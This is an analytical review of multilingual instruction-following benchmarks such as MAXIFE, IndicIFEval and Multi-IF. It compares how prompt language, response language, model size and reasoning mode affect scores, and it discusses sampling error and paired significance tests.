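Researchers can use two comparisons to separate how well a model reads the prompt from how well it writes the answer. They can keep the prompt in English and change the answer language, which shows how much harder it is for the model to write and meet constraints in that language. They can also keep the answer language fixed and change the prompt language, which shows how much the model's performance depends on understanding the prompt.

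Liu and colleagues made both comparisons possible by adding a sentence such as "Your response should be in Zulu" to MAXIFE's English prompts. The task in one prompt is to write a song protesting a teacher's unreasonable behaviour, in 60 to 80 words, with identical first and last sentences. The table shows their Zulu results beside the ordinary MAXIFE scores, in per cent.

| Prompt | Answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
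|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 69.57 | 78.11 |
| English | Zulu | 49.80 | 76.92 |
| Zulu | Zulu | 30.14 | 60.29 |

With English prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell 20 points when the answer had to be in Zulu. It fell another 20 when the prompt was in Zulu too. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score fell only one point when the answer had to be in Zulu, but 17 more when the prompt was also in Zulu, so nearly all of its language gap seems to come from the prompt.

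Liu and colleagues repeated this for 22 languages, which they group by the amount of digital text and other resources available.

| Languages | GPT-3.5 Turbo, same-language prompts | GPT-3.5 Turbo, English prompts | Gemini 1.5 Flash, same-language prompts | Gemini 1.5 Flash, English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 68.01 | 68.59 | 76.73 | 78.18 |
| Medium-resource | 58.65 | 67.04 | 72.26 | 77.85 |
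| Low-resource | 31.53 | 52.73 | 65.84 | 74.62 |

English prompts made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores in high-resource languages, but raised them by 8 points in medium-resource languages and 21 points in low-resource ones. Its low-resource scores had been 38 points below its English score, so English prompts closed over half the gap.

The scores for individual instructions also suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo often didn't understand the Zulu prompts. It scored 0% on ending a Zulu response with a given emoji and 26% on highlighting parts of it with double asterisks, though neither task requires any ability to write Zulu. With Romanian prompts, it scored 47% and 98%.

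The gains are not an exact measure of comprehension, partly because of how Liu and colleagues chose the models. They first tried the method on a small sample with all five models, then ran the full experiment only on the two for which it had worked relatively well. The other three would probably have gained less.

The paper's description of the experiment also leaves out whether a response in the wrong language lost points. With English prompts, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 79.84% in Malagasy, slightly more than the 78.11% it scored in English. The model may write Malagasy that well, but any answers it gave in English could still have passed many of the format checks.

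Some instructions become unclear when the languages differ. For example, one MAXIFE instruction is to repeat the request without any changes before answering. If the request is in English and the response must be in Zulu, the model can't repeat the request unchanged and still respond entirely in Zulu.

Poor translation may also contribute to the gain from English prompts. Enomoto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Fair Comparison without Translationese*, point out that comparisons favouring English instructions often use prompts translated from English. An awkward Zulu translation would lower the score for Zulu prompts even if the model read Zulu well. But *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), which tests whether models answer in the intended language across about 200 languages, reports only a modest correlation between the quality of translated prompts and success in low-resource languages.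 Bad translation probably explains only part of the gain.

### Do newer models still do better with English prompts?

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash are long out of date. Tests on newer models mostly show no advantage for English prompts, though none repeats Liu and colleagues' experiment.

*The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026) has the closest design, a Spanish-to-Chinese translation test in which the output is always Chinese and only the prompt language changes. GPT-5.2's translations averaged 8.33 for quality with English prompts, 8.33 with Spanish and 8.20 with Chinese. But all three are high-resource languages, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had also gained almost nothing from English prompts in such languages.

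*Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) compares system prompts (standing instructions that come before a user's question) in English with system prompts in the language of the question. Across three models and three benchmarks, the English ones gave slightly lower accuracy. The difference was larger in *CulturALL* (2026), a benchmark of culturally specific tasks, where accuracy was 8.08% lower with English translations than with the original prompts. Translation can lose cultural details that the answer depends on, but this is much less of a problem for an instruction to write 60 words.

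Newer models also have less to gain from English prompts. On the translated prompts of Jayakumar and colleagues, GPT-5 averaged 88.9% over 14 Indic languages and 95.0% in English. If English prompts can't raise its scores above its English level, the average gain is at most about six points. The gain could be larger in Sanskrit, where GPT-5 scored 80.4%. These newer tests don't establish how much English prompts help in languages with as little text as Quechua, where they added 18 points to Gemini 1.5 Flash's score.

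### Asking for English in an Indic language

Jayakumar and colleagues also report results for the opposite direction, in which an Indic prompt asks for an English answer. These results come from IFEval's three instructions about letter case. The answer language and the constraint are the same as in the original English prompts, and only the prompt language differs.

Even in Hindi, the language gap for these instructions was 0.28 (28 percentage points), compared with 0.11 to 0.16 for the other types of instruction. The gap also varied widely by model family, from 0.08 for Gemma to over 0.50 for Llama and Aya models.

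Difficulty writing English can't explain this, because the baseline is the same models' performance on English prompts. Jayakumar and colleagues read some of the responses and found two kinds of failure:

- The model answered in the language of the prompt, although the prompt said "Respond in English."
- The model answered in English but broke the rule about capital letters.

In the first case, the model answered in the user's language, as it usually does, despite an explicit instruction to use another. In the second, it followed the instruction about language but not the one about capitals. This may be because Hindi has no capital letters, so instructions about them are rare in Hindi text.

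Jayakumar and colleagues don't report how common each failure was. Running a language detector on the failed responses would give a rough count and show developers whether to work on language switching or the capitals rule.

The 0.28 may slightly understate the problem, because an answer in Hindi script always passes an instruction that limits the number of words in capitals. CL-IFEval can't show this weakness because its developers removed the letter-case prompts.

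### Answering in the requested language

Zeng and colleagues report percentage scores for IFEval's instruction to answer in a named language across Marco-Bench-MIF's 30 languages. The table compares some of these scores with each model's average accuracy on the whole benchmark.

| Model | Response language | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 95.69 | 62.96 |
| GPT-4o | 95.43 | 79.73 |
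| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.03 | 80.93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.82 | 63.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.38 | 75.11 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 75.56 | 48.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.34 | 38.62 |

Answering in the right language and following other instructions are different skills. Aya Expanse 32B scored 12 points below Llama 3.3 70B on the whole benchmark but 13 points above it on response language. The 32B model led GPT-4o by a quarter of a point, and the 8B model scored below every commercial model tested, so the scores don't support Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that Aya Expanse models outperform commercial ones regardless of size.

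A response can pass this instruction without doing what the user asked, as one of their examples shows. A Chinese prompt asks for a joke, written only in Swahili, that contains the words "Thursday" and "merge". GPT-4o told a joke in Chinese and failed. Aya Expanse 32B wrote a sentence in something close to Swahili, and Zeng and colleagues mark it correct. But the sentence doesn't contain "Alhamisi", the Swahili word for Thursday, and it includes the stray word "tuck". In their English translation, it is about merging the misfortunes of Saturday and Thursday, and it hardly reads as a joke.

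A failure can be equally misleading. Gemma models scored 11 points lower on the language instruction with English prompts than with Indic ones. (Jayakumar and colleagues give this figure for the letter-case instructions at one point, but their explanation only fits the language instruction.) The main reason seems to be that Gemma tends to add translations or transliterations in brackets when the prompt is in English. That breaks a rule against using other languages, so the rejection is correct, but it isn't evidence that Gemma can't write the language. Somebody who asks for Hindi in English may well want these additions.

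Translation can also make the instruction easier. An English prompt that requires a Hindi answer is a cross-lingual instruction, but once it is translated into Hindi, the model only has to answer in the language of the prompt. An average over translated prompts may therefore mix the two kinds of request.

*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) uses a stricter measure than IFEval, which gives the whole response a single language label. The paper reports a line-level pass rate, the share of responses in which every line is in the requested language. Longer responses are more likely to fail. If a model gets each line right 99% of the time, independently of the others, only 82% of its 20-line responses will pass.

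### Separate scores for meaning, language and constraint

*Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates the abilities more fully. Its benchmark, MTM-Bench, varies the languages of the instruction, the source text and the response. For example, a model might get a Spanish instruction to summarize an English notice in Chinese. Three languages in three roles make 27 combinations, and the benchmark tests each on the same 90 items.

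Each response gets three marks, each 0 or 1: whether the meaning is right ($SC$), whether the response is in the required language ($LC$), and whether it meets constraints such as a single sentence or a banned word ($CC$). Overall success is the product,

$$JS = SC \cdot LC \cdot CC,$$

so a response has to pass all three. The separate marks show which requirement a failed response missed.

Across 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores varied much more with the response language than with the language of the instruction or the source text. The number of languages mattered less, since models scored about the same when only the response language was different as when all three languages were different.

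This seems to contradict the MAXIFE results, in which the prompt language accounted for most of Gemini 1.5 Flash's gap in Zulu. The results probably differ because Zhan and colleagues used only English, Spanish and Chinese, and current models handle prompts in those languages well. A similar test with Zulu could easily show a larger effect of the instruction language.

The scoring rules may also account for part of the response-language effect. In a Chinese response, almost any word in Latin letters counts as foreign unless it is on a list of permitted names, so "Zoom" passes but "Room 327" fails. In a Spanish response, the program looks for particular kinds of English words, such as month names and common function words, and could miss others.

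Zhan and colleagues had people check the automatic marks. The reviewers changed 7.3% of the marks on 300 routine responses and 18.2% of those on 1,022 borderline ones. The team had no native or near-native Spanish speaker, so the Spanish marks are the least certain.

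## What the per-language pass rates have found

The newest scores for individual languages come from IndicIFEval-Trans, which Jayakumar and colleagues published in February 2026. They ran 22 models on the 321 prompts that reviewers accepted in all 14 Indic languages, and on the same prompts in English. The table gives loose prompt-level accuracy, in per cent, for 12 of the models. The gap is the English score minus the Indic average, in percentage points.

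| Model | English | Indic average | Gap | Hindi | Sanskrit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 90.0 | 5.3 | 91.0 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.9 | 6.1 | 92.8 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.3 | 87.5 | 8.8 | 89.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.9 | 79.8 | 12.1 | 88.8 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 76.1 | 12.1 | 85.0 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.2 | 72.8 | 14.4 | 78.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.4 | 72.4 | 17.0 | 77.3 | 51.7 |
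| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6 | 72.0 | 19.6 | 79.4 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.2 | 62.7 | 25.5 | 74.1 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.5 | 60.6 | 27.9 | 71.0 | 51.1 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 77.3 | 38.8 | 38.5 | 70.4 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 38.2 | 43.4 | 53.6 | 32.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro failed about 15 of the 321 prompts in English and about 32 in the average Indic language. Its failure rate roughly doubled, but it still followed about nine in ten prompts. Llama 3.1 8B failed 59 prompts in English and 198 in the average Indic language.

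A model's English score is a poor predictor of its score in Indic languages. Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B scored within a third of a percentage point of each other on English IFEval, but in Tamil they scored 73.2%, 60.8% and 54.5%. A developer who chose among them by English score alone could easily pick the worst one for Tamil users.

Across all 22 models, the average pass rate was 65.4% in Hindi and 47.1% in Sanskrit, with the other 12 languages in between. Hindi has far more digital text than the other languages, and Sanskrit is an ancient language that few people use every day. Testing only Hindi would overstate how well some models do in the other languages. GPT-5, for example, scored two points lower in Hindi than in English, but 15 points lower in Sanskrit.

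The order of the languages is less clear for the best models. Gemini 3 Pro did best in Punjabi (93.2%) and worst in Odia (86.0%). With 321 prompts, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about three points, so most of the differences between its languages could be due to chance.

Jayakumar and colleagues also compare four proprietary models with the two best open-weight models, which anyone can download. They put the open-weight gap in Hindi at about 0.03, or 3 points, and describe it as nearly converging with the proprietary one. In their table, however, the open-weight gap averages 7.7 points (3.2 for Gemma 3 27B and 12.2 for Llama 3.3 70B), compared with 4.1 for the proprietary models. The 0.03 may come from instruction-level scores, which usually show smaller gaps.

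### Averages for newer models

Some developers of newer models publish a score on MAXIFE, the 23-language benchmark by Liu and colleagues, as one average across all the languages. The 2026 model card for Qwen3.5, from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists this average beside each model's score on the English IFEval.

| Model | IFEval (English) | MAXIFE (23 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8 | 88.4 |
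| Qwen3.5 397B | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 93.4 | 84.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 90.9 | 79.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 72.8 |

The highest score so far is 89.2, for Qwen3.7-Max, in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7* announcement of May 2026.

The six models in the table score within four points of each other on IFEval, but their MAXIFE scores are spread over almost 16 points. Kimi K2.5 ranks second on IFEval and last on MAXIFE. MAXIFE uses its own instructions, so the difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure a language gap. Kimi K2.5 may be weak in other languages, or it may be weak at MAXIFE's instructions in every language, including English. An English score on MAXIFE for each model would show which.

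It's also risky to compare these averages with the older ones from Liu and colleagues, because the scoring may differ. Liu and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, while the model card reports "accuracy", which may count only fully correct responses. Their best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 80.6%, and Claude 4.5 Opus scores lower despite being a much stronger model.

### Model size

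The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families come in several sizes, measured in billions of parameters (B), the numbers that a model learns in training. On IndicIFEval-Trans, size affects their scores differently in English than in Indic languages.

| Model | English | Indic average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.4 | 25.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.4 | 37.5 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.0 | 54.3 | 30.7 |
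| Qwen3 8B | 88.2 | 62.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.8 | 71.1 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.2 | 72.8 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 65.1 | 26.1 | 39.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.9 | 60.1 | 21.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.0 | 73.6 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 76.1 | 12.1 |

Qwen3 stops improving at 8B in English, but in the Indic languages it gains another eight points between 8B and 14B. Testing only in English would therefore miss the benefit of the larger model. Jayakumar and colleagues note that gains in the Indic languages are also small above 12B to 14B. Models can still do better, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 14 points higher than the best Gemma.

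Training can make as much difference as size, so size matters less than these two families suggest. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size, but Llama 3.3 scored 11 points higher on the Indic prompts and only three points higher in English. On Marco-Bench-MIF, the 30-language benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, Llama 3.3 scored 73.8% and Llama 3.1 scored 53.6%.

Zeng and colleagues write that models of 70B and over have 45–60% higher absolute accuracy than 8B ones, but the gaps in their own results are smaller. Qwen2.5 rises from 55.7% at 7B to 74.9% at 72B, a gain of 19 points. The largest difference between any 8B model and any model known to be over 70B is 39.5 points, and those two models are from different families.

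Recent small models do well on MAXIFE. LLM Stats, a website that collects published benchmark scores, lists Qwen3.5 27B at 88.0%, almost level with the 397B version at 88.2%. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, but it uses only 17 billion of them for each token.

### Thinking before answering

Qwen3 models can reason before they answer (the thinking mode) or answer directly, so researchers can compare the two modes in the same model. Jayakumar and colleagues found that the thinking mode raised accuracy by roughly five to eight points. It also narrowed the gap between English and the Indic languages at nearly every model size.

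The smallest model, at 0.6B, was the exception. Its gap barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.35. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that such a small model can't make good use of the extra steps. The larger models all benefited about equally.

On CAPITU, the Brazilian Portuguese benchmark, Qwen3 235B also did better on word endings when it reasoned before answering. Both comparisons use Qwen3 models, so other models might gain more or less.

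### The languages a model has learned

Marco-Bench-MIF covers more languages than the other benchmarks here, though the models tested on it date from 2024 or earlier. The table gives percentage scores for 12 of its 30 languages. These scores appear to be averages of the four accuracies. The last column is the average over all the models tested.

| Language | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Aya Expanse 32B | All models |
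|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.3 | 87.8 | 90.5 | 74.3 | 76.2 |
| Spanish | 87.0 | 84.2 | 84.6 | 73.9 | 72.3 |
| German | 84.4 | 84.2 | 82.3 | 75.3 | 70.7 |
| Russian | 80.9 | 78.6 | 72.2 | 69.3 | 63.6 |
| Polish | 74.5 | 73.0 | 68.7 | 66.5 | 58.6 |
| Ukrainian | 78.0 | 78.1 | 54.7 | 66.1 | 58.5 |
| Hebrew | 82.3 | 80.9 | 78.5 | 70.8 | 56.5 |
| Urdu | 80.6 | 79.8 | 73.7 | 56.2 | 53.7 |
| Nepali | 80.2 | 78.8 | 73.8 | 41.5 | 50.0 |
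| Swahili | 81.3 | 79.3 | 73.3 | 39.8 | 49.7 |
| Kazakh | 75.6 | 74.8 | 64.2 | 32.4 | 44.8 |
| Yoruba | 62.3 | 59.1 | 37.5 | 19.1 | 29.2 |

Yoruba has the lowest pass rate for all four models and on average, by a wide margin. Excluding Yoruba, the pass rates of the two strongest models vary much less by language than the average does. GPT-4o scored almost the same in Swahili as in Russian, although Russian has far more text to train on.

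Zeng and colleagues draw several conclusions that their own table contradicts:

- They cite Llama 3.3 70B's 78.5% in Hebrew and 54.7% in Urdu as a sign of trouble with scripts written from right to left. But 54.7% is the Ukrainian score. The Urdu score is 73.7%, five points below the Hebrew one.
- They put low-resource languages such as Yoruba, Nepali and Kazakh at 50–60% even for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its scores were 62.3%, 80.2% and 75.6%.
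- They give Yoruba and Kazakh as languages in which even GPT-4o scores less than 60%. That is true of Yoruba, but GPT-4o scored 74.8% in Kazakh.
- They credit Aya Expanse 32B with 56.2% in Hindi, which isn't one of the benchmark's languages. The figure is for Urdu.

These corrections matter for the paper's main finding, a gap of 25 to 35 points between high-resource and low-resource languages. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap is four points between German and Nepali and nine between German and Kazakh. Only Yoruba is more than 20 points behind German. The gaps are larger when averaged over all models because the average includes many small models.

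Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored lower in Polish than in Kazakh, although Polish has much more digital text. These models are unlikely to be worse at Polish than at Kazakh, so some of the Polish prompts or checkers may be faulty.

Aya Expanse gives the clearest evidence that training on a language matters. Cohere built it for 23 languages, 21 of which are in Marco-Bench-MIF. The 32B model averages 69.9% across the 20 of these that aren't English, four points below its English score. In the nine languages it wasn't built for, it averages 45.5%. Its best score among those nine is in Malay (64.8%), which is very similar to Indonesian, one of the 23.

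The same explanation fits Aya Expanse's results on Indic languages. Of the 14 languages that Jayakumar and colleagues tested, Aya Expanse was built only for Hindi. The 32B model scored 70.4% in Hindi, seven points below its English score, and 26.5% in Telugu. The paper describes the Aya family as struggling to transfer its instruction-following "despite its multilingual focus", but the term "multilingual" isn't very informative without a list of the languages a model was built for.

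Liu and colleagues sorted the languages in MAXIFE into three levels based on number of speakers, amount of text online, available language software, and support from related languages. The table shows MAXIFE's loose scores for each level and for three individual languages. These scores include partial credit, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages above.

| Languages | Average | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
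|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource (7) | 78.7 | 84.5 | 84.9 | 79.1 | 76.9 | 68.2 |
| Medium-resource (8) | 74.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 76.6 | 72.3 | 58.7 |
| Low-resource (8) | 62.0 | 73.8 | 71.2 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 31.5 |
| Swedish | 81.4 | 87.6 | 89.6 | 82.5 | 77.7 | 69.4 |
| English | 79.7 | 84.9 | 86.2 | 79.9 | 78.1 | 69.6 |
| Quechua | 46.5 | 68.2 | 39.5 | 47.0 | 48.4 | 29.5 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest of the five models, lowers the low-resource average considerably. Without it, the gap between high- and low-resource languages shrinks from 16.7 points to 11.7, and leaving out Quechua as well reduces it to nine. In Quechua, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 29 points more than GPT-4o, the other of the two best models. The two were within five points of each other in every other low-resource language except Tamil, where GPT-4o led by just over five.

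Swedish, Portuguese and Romanian all have higher averages than English on MAXIFE, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in Indonesian, with 87.8%. Liu and colleagues don't explain the Swedish result but call for further tests. It seems unlikely that the models know Swedish better than English, so the Swedish prompts may be slightly easier to follow, or their checkers slightly more lenient.

Resource levels predict average scores better than they predict the scores of individual languages. GPT-4o scored 80.1% in Kyrgyz, a low-resource language, and 78.2% in Hindi, a medium-resource one. It also did better in Zulu than in Telugu, which has many more speakers and more text online.

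An experiment by Valero and colleagues gives more direct evidence on whether knowing a language better helps a model follow instructions in it. They gave Qwen3 8B extra training on Basque text, then merged it with the ordinary version, which can follow instructions, by combining the two models' parameters into one model. The table shows Basque scores on knowledge and comprehension tests and on the Basque IFEval (strict instruction-level accuracy, with five worked examples in the prompt).

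| Version of Qwen3 8B | Knowledge and comprehension | Basque IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 44.1 | 54.1 |
| Linear merge | 55.8 | 43.4 |
| DARE merge | 52.4 | 61.0 |

The linear merge, a weighted combination of the two models, improved the model's Basque but lowered its instruction score by 11 points. Valero and colleagues conclude that better command of a language doesn't necessarily bring better instruction-following. The linear merge fits that conclusion, but DARE, which randomly drops some of the changes from training and enlarges the rest, improved both the model's Basque and its instruction score. The linear merge's lower score therefore probably came from damage to the model's ability to follow instructions in any language, rather than from the Basque training.

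No merging method worked everywhere. With Llama 3.1 8B, DARE raised the Basque score from 40.2% to 50.8% but lowered the Spanish score from 63.8% to 23.6%.

### Conversations with several turns

In most of these benchmarks, each test is a single prompt and answer. *Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended IFEval to conversations in which the user makes three requests. The first request is an IFEval prompt. Each of the next two adds an instruction, such as to rewrite the answer in capitals, and the earlier instructions still apply.

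Llama 3.1 405B wrote the follow-up requests and translated the conversations from English into seven languages. Annotators then corrected the translations, rewriting about 15% of them. The benchmark has 4,501 conversations. The score for each turn is the average of IFEval's four accuracies, with the per-prompt accuracies measured per conversation instead.

OpenAI's o1-preview and Llama 3.1 405B scored highest at the third turn, both with 70.7%. o1-preview had scored 87.7% at the first turn and 78.3% at the second, while Llama 3.1 405B had started at 85.4%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest at the third turn, with 49.6%. The averages in the next table are calculated from the paper's scores for all 14 models.

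| Language | First turn | Second turn | Third turn | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.5 | 75.9 | 68.6 | 16.0 |
| Spanish | 83.1 | 72.1 | 63.1 | 20.1 |
| Portuguese | 82.0 | 71.0 | 62.8 | 19.2 |
| Italian | 81.9 | 71.9 | 63.3 | 18.6 |
| French | 81.3 | 72.9 | 64.1 | 17.2 |
| Chinese | 76.9 | 66.7 | 58.9 | 18.0 |
| Russian | 76.5 | 60.1 | 49.2 | 27.3 |
| Hindi | 74.2 | 64.6 | 56.3 | 18.0 |

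The score falls partly because half of it depends on conversations in which the model has followed every instruction so far, and each turn adds another chance to fail. This can also widen the gap between languages. Suppose a model follows 95% of instructions in English and 90% in Hindi, and its failures are independent. In conversations with four instructions, it will follow all four 81.5% of the time in English and 65.6% of the time in Hindi, which widens the gap from five points to about 16.

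Models also stop following instructions that they followed earlier, which He and colleagues call forgetting. They measure it as the share of instructions followed at one turn that the model breaks at the next. They were surprised to find it more common between the first and second turns than between the second and third. Larger Llama models forgot less than smaller ones. o1-preview and o1-mini, which both reason before answering, later followed around a quarter of the instructions they had missed, a larger share than the other models.

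He and colleagues report that every model did worse in other languages than in English. This is true at the third turn but not at the first, where o1-preview scored 85.6% in English and higher in six of the seven other languages. It ranked seventh of 14 models in English and first in every other language. The English set has more conversations and a different mix of instructions than the other sets, because the team left some instructions untranslated, including ones about capital letters, and later dropped some sensitive prompts.

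The Russian results are the strangest. At the first turn, Russian was level with Chinese and above Hindi, but by the third it was seven points below Hindi. Every model lost more than ten points in Russian between the first and second turns. He et al. suggest that a lack of training data is the cause, but Russian is one of the largest languages on the web, and a lack of data should have lowered the first-turn scores just as much. Errors were especially common in Russian on instructions about how a response starts or ends. A faulty closing phrase in the added requests, or a checker that mishandles Russian, could produce this pattern in all 14 models.

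Developers still use Multi-IF but usually publish only an overall score. LLM Stats lists scores for 20 models, with an average of 72.9%. The highest is 80.6%, for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, released in July 2025. o1-preview's original score, averaged over the three turns, is 78.9%. If the developers average the turns in the same way, the best listed score is less than two points higher than o1-preview's.

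### Which instructions lose most outside English

The benchmarks group their instructions differently, but they agree fairly well on which kinds suffer most in other languages.

| Benchmark | Weakest kinds of instruction | Strongest kinds of instruction |
|---|---|---|
| IndicIFEval-Trans | Answering in English with a rule about capitals; including keywords | Format; avoiding keywords |
| MAXIFE | Punctuation and other marks; exact repetition; keywords | Style; tone |
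| Multi-IF | Length; combinations such as repeating the request; first and last phrases in Russian and Chinese | Format |

Format instructions, such as giving five bullet points, are much the same task in any language. But a required keyword or an exact repetition depends on the precise characters of the text, so a model has to write the right form of a word in a language it may know less well. Multi-IF found high error rates for length instructions in every language, including English, so a weak score on them in Hindi isn't necessarily a language gap.

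The "keyword" group in IndicIFEval has 13 types of instruction, but only four of them come from IFEval's own keyword group. The others include using no commas, adding a title, putting the response in quotation marks and repeating the request. A large gap for this group could therefore have little to do with keywords. This doesn't affect the finding that models are better at avoiding keywords than at including them, because Jayakumar and colleagues looked at those instructions separately.

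In MAXIFE, the kinds of instruction that models follow well and those they follow poorly differ partly in how they are graded. An LLM judge scores style and tone, and it can overlook a small lapse in tone. A program checks keywords and repetition, and it will reject a single wrong letter when comparing two sentences. GPT-4o scored above 95% on style and tone in English. Liu and colleagues report that it did worse on keywords and repetition in Indonesian, and much worse in Telugu.

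The findings differ most on punctuation. Liu and colleagues found that instructions about punctuation marks were especially hard in scripts such as Telugu's. Zeng and colleagues found that the best models' pass rates on punctuation differed by less than three points between Arabic and Chinese, the smallest difference for any kind of instruction. But IFEval's only punctuation instruction is to use no commas, which is easier than placing particular marks correctly. Comparing Arabic with Chinese also doesn't show how far both are behind English. For IFEval's combination instructions, the largest difference that Zeng and colleagues highlight is 19 points, which fits the trouble models have with repetition in the other benchmarks.

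IndicIFEval-Ground, the half of the benchmark built from Indic texts, ranks the models very differently.

| Model | Translated prompts | Prompts from Indic texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.9 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.1 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.3 | 52.7 |

Llama 3.1 8B is 52 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the translated prompts but slightly ahead on the others, where it leads by 14 points in Sanskrit. This lead doesn't show that Llama writes better Sanskrit. Llama may write shorter answers, which would help with some instructions. If a prompt asks for a word exactly twice, for example, a longer answer has more chances to use it a third time. Weak models may also do better on the prompts that weren't translated because each has only one condition, while many of the translated prompts have two or three. Comparing the models'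 response lengths and their scores for each type of instruction would test both explanations.

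## When a gap between languages is a gap in the model

A model that passes 95% of prompts in English and 90% in Hindi may be worse at following instructions in Hindi. The gap could also come from chance, differences between the two sets of prompts, or checkers that wrongly reject more Hindi responses. Each of these can produce a gap of several points, and the two best models on IndicIFEval have gaps of only five or six.

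### Sampling error

A benchmark's prompts are a small selection from all those its developers could have written, and another selection would give a slightly different score. If a model passes a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ independent checks, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}.$$

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If developers repeatedly drew new sets of prompts, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true pass rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error beside every score, but the score tables for M-IFEval and IndicIFEval omit it.

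The formula is less accurate for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 100 items in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and found that the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a model passes every item, the interval has zero width. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem and never goes above 100%.

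| Score | Passes | Usual 95% interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, all Spanish instructions | 127 of 137 | 88.3–97.1% | 87.1–96.0% |
| o1, Spanish-specific instructions | 18 of 24 | 57.7–92.3% | 55.1–88.0% |
| A model that passes all four prompts of one type | 4 of 4 | 100–100% | 51.0–100% |
| A model at 90% on IndicIFEval-Trans | 289 of 321 | 86.8–93.3% | 86.3–92.8% |

The 4.4-point margin on o1's Spanish score could be slightly too small, because the 137 checks come from only 115 responses. If instructions in the same prompt always passed or failed together, the margin would be 5.2 points.

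This problem is worse for averages over several languages. Gemini 3 Pro's Indic average comes from 14 × 321 = 4,494 responses, but they answer only 321 different prompts. The margin would be 0.9 points if all the responses were independent, and 3.3 points if a prompt that failed in one language always failed in the others. Miller found that the correct standard error for a mathematics test translated into ten languages was 1.9 times the naive one.

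A score difference between languages can be too large for chance and still come from the prompts rather than the model's ability. o1 scored 6.0 points higher on M-IFEval's Spanish instructions than on the English IFEval, with a margin of error of 4.9 points. This gap is unlikely to be chance, but the Spanish prompts aren't translations of the English ones and may be easier.

### What parallel prompts add

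Parallel prompts remove much of this uncertainty, because a prompt that is hard in English is usually hard in Hindi too. McNemar's test uses only the prompts that the model passes in one language and fails in the other. If the model is equally good in both languages, each of these prompts is as likely to fail in one as in the other. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

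GPT-5 passed 305 of the 321 prompts in English and 298 in Hindi, a gap of 2.2 points. If the scores are treated as two separate samples, the margin of error on their difference is 3.7 points, so the gap could be chance. A paired comparison would depend on how many prompts the model failed in both languages, but Jayakumar and colleagues report only the totals.

| Failed in both languages | Failed only in Hindi | Failed only in English | Margin on the 2.2-point gap | p-value |
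|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 1 | ±1.8 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 15 | 8 | ±2.9 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 22 | 15 | ±3.7 | 0.32 |

If the failures hardly overlap, pairing gains nothing. If nearly all the English failures recur in Hindi, the margin halves, which would otherwise take about four times as many prompts. Miller gives a general formula for two scores $A$ and $B$ on the same items:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\text{Corr}(A,B)}.$$

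With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the formula implies that pairing halves the variance (the square of the standard error). Miller's worked example incorrectly gives the reduction as a third.

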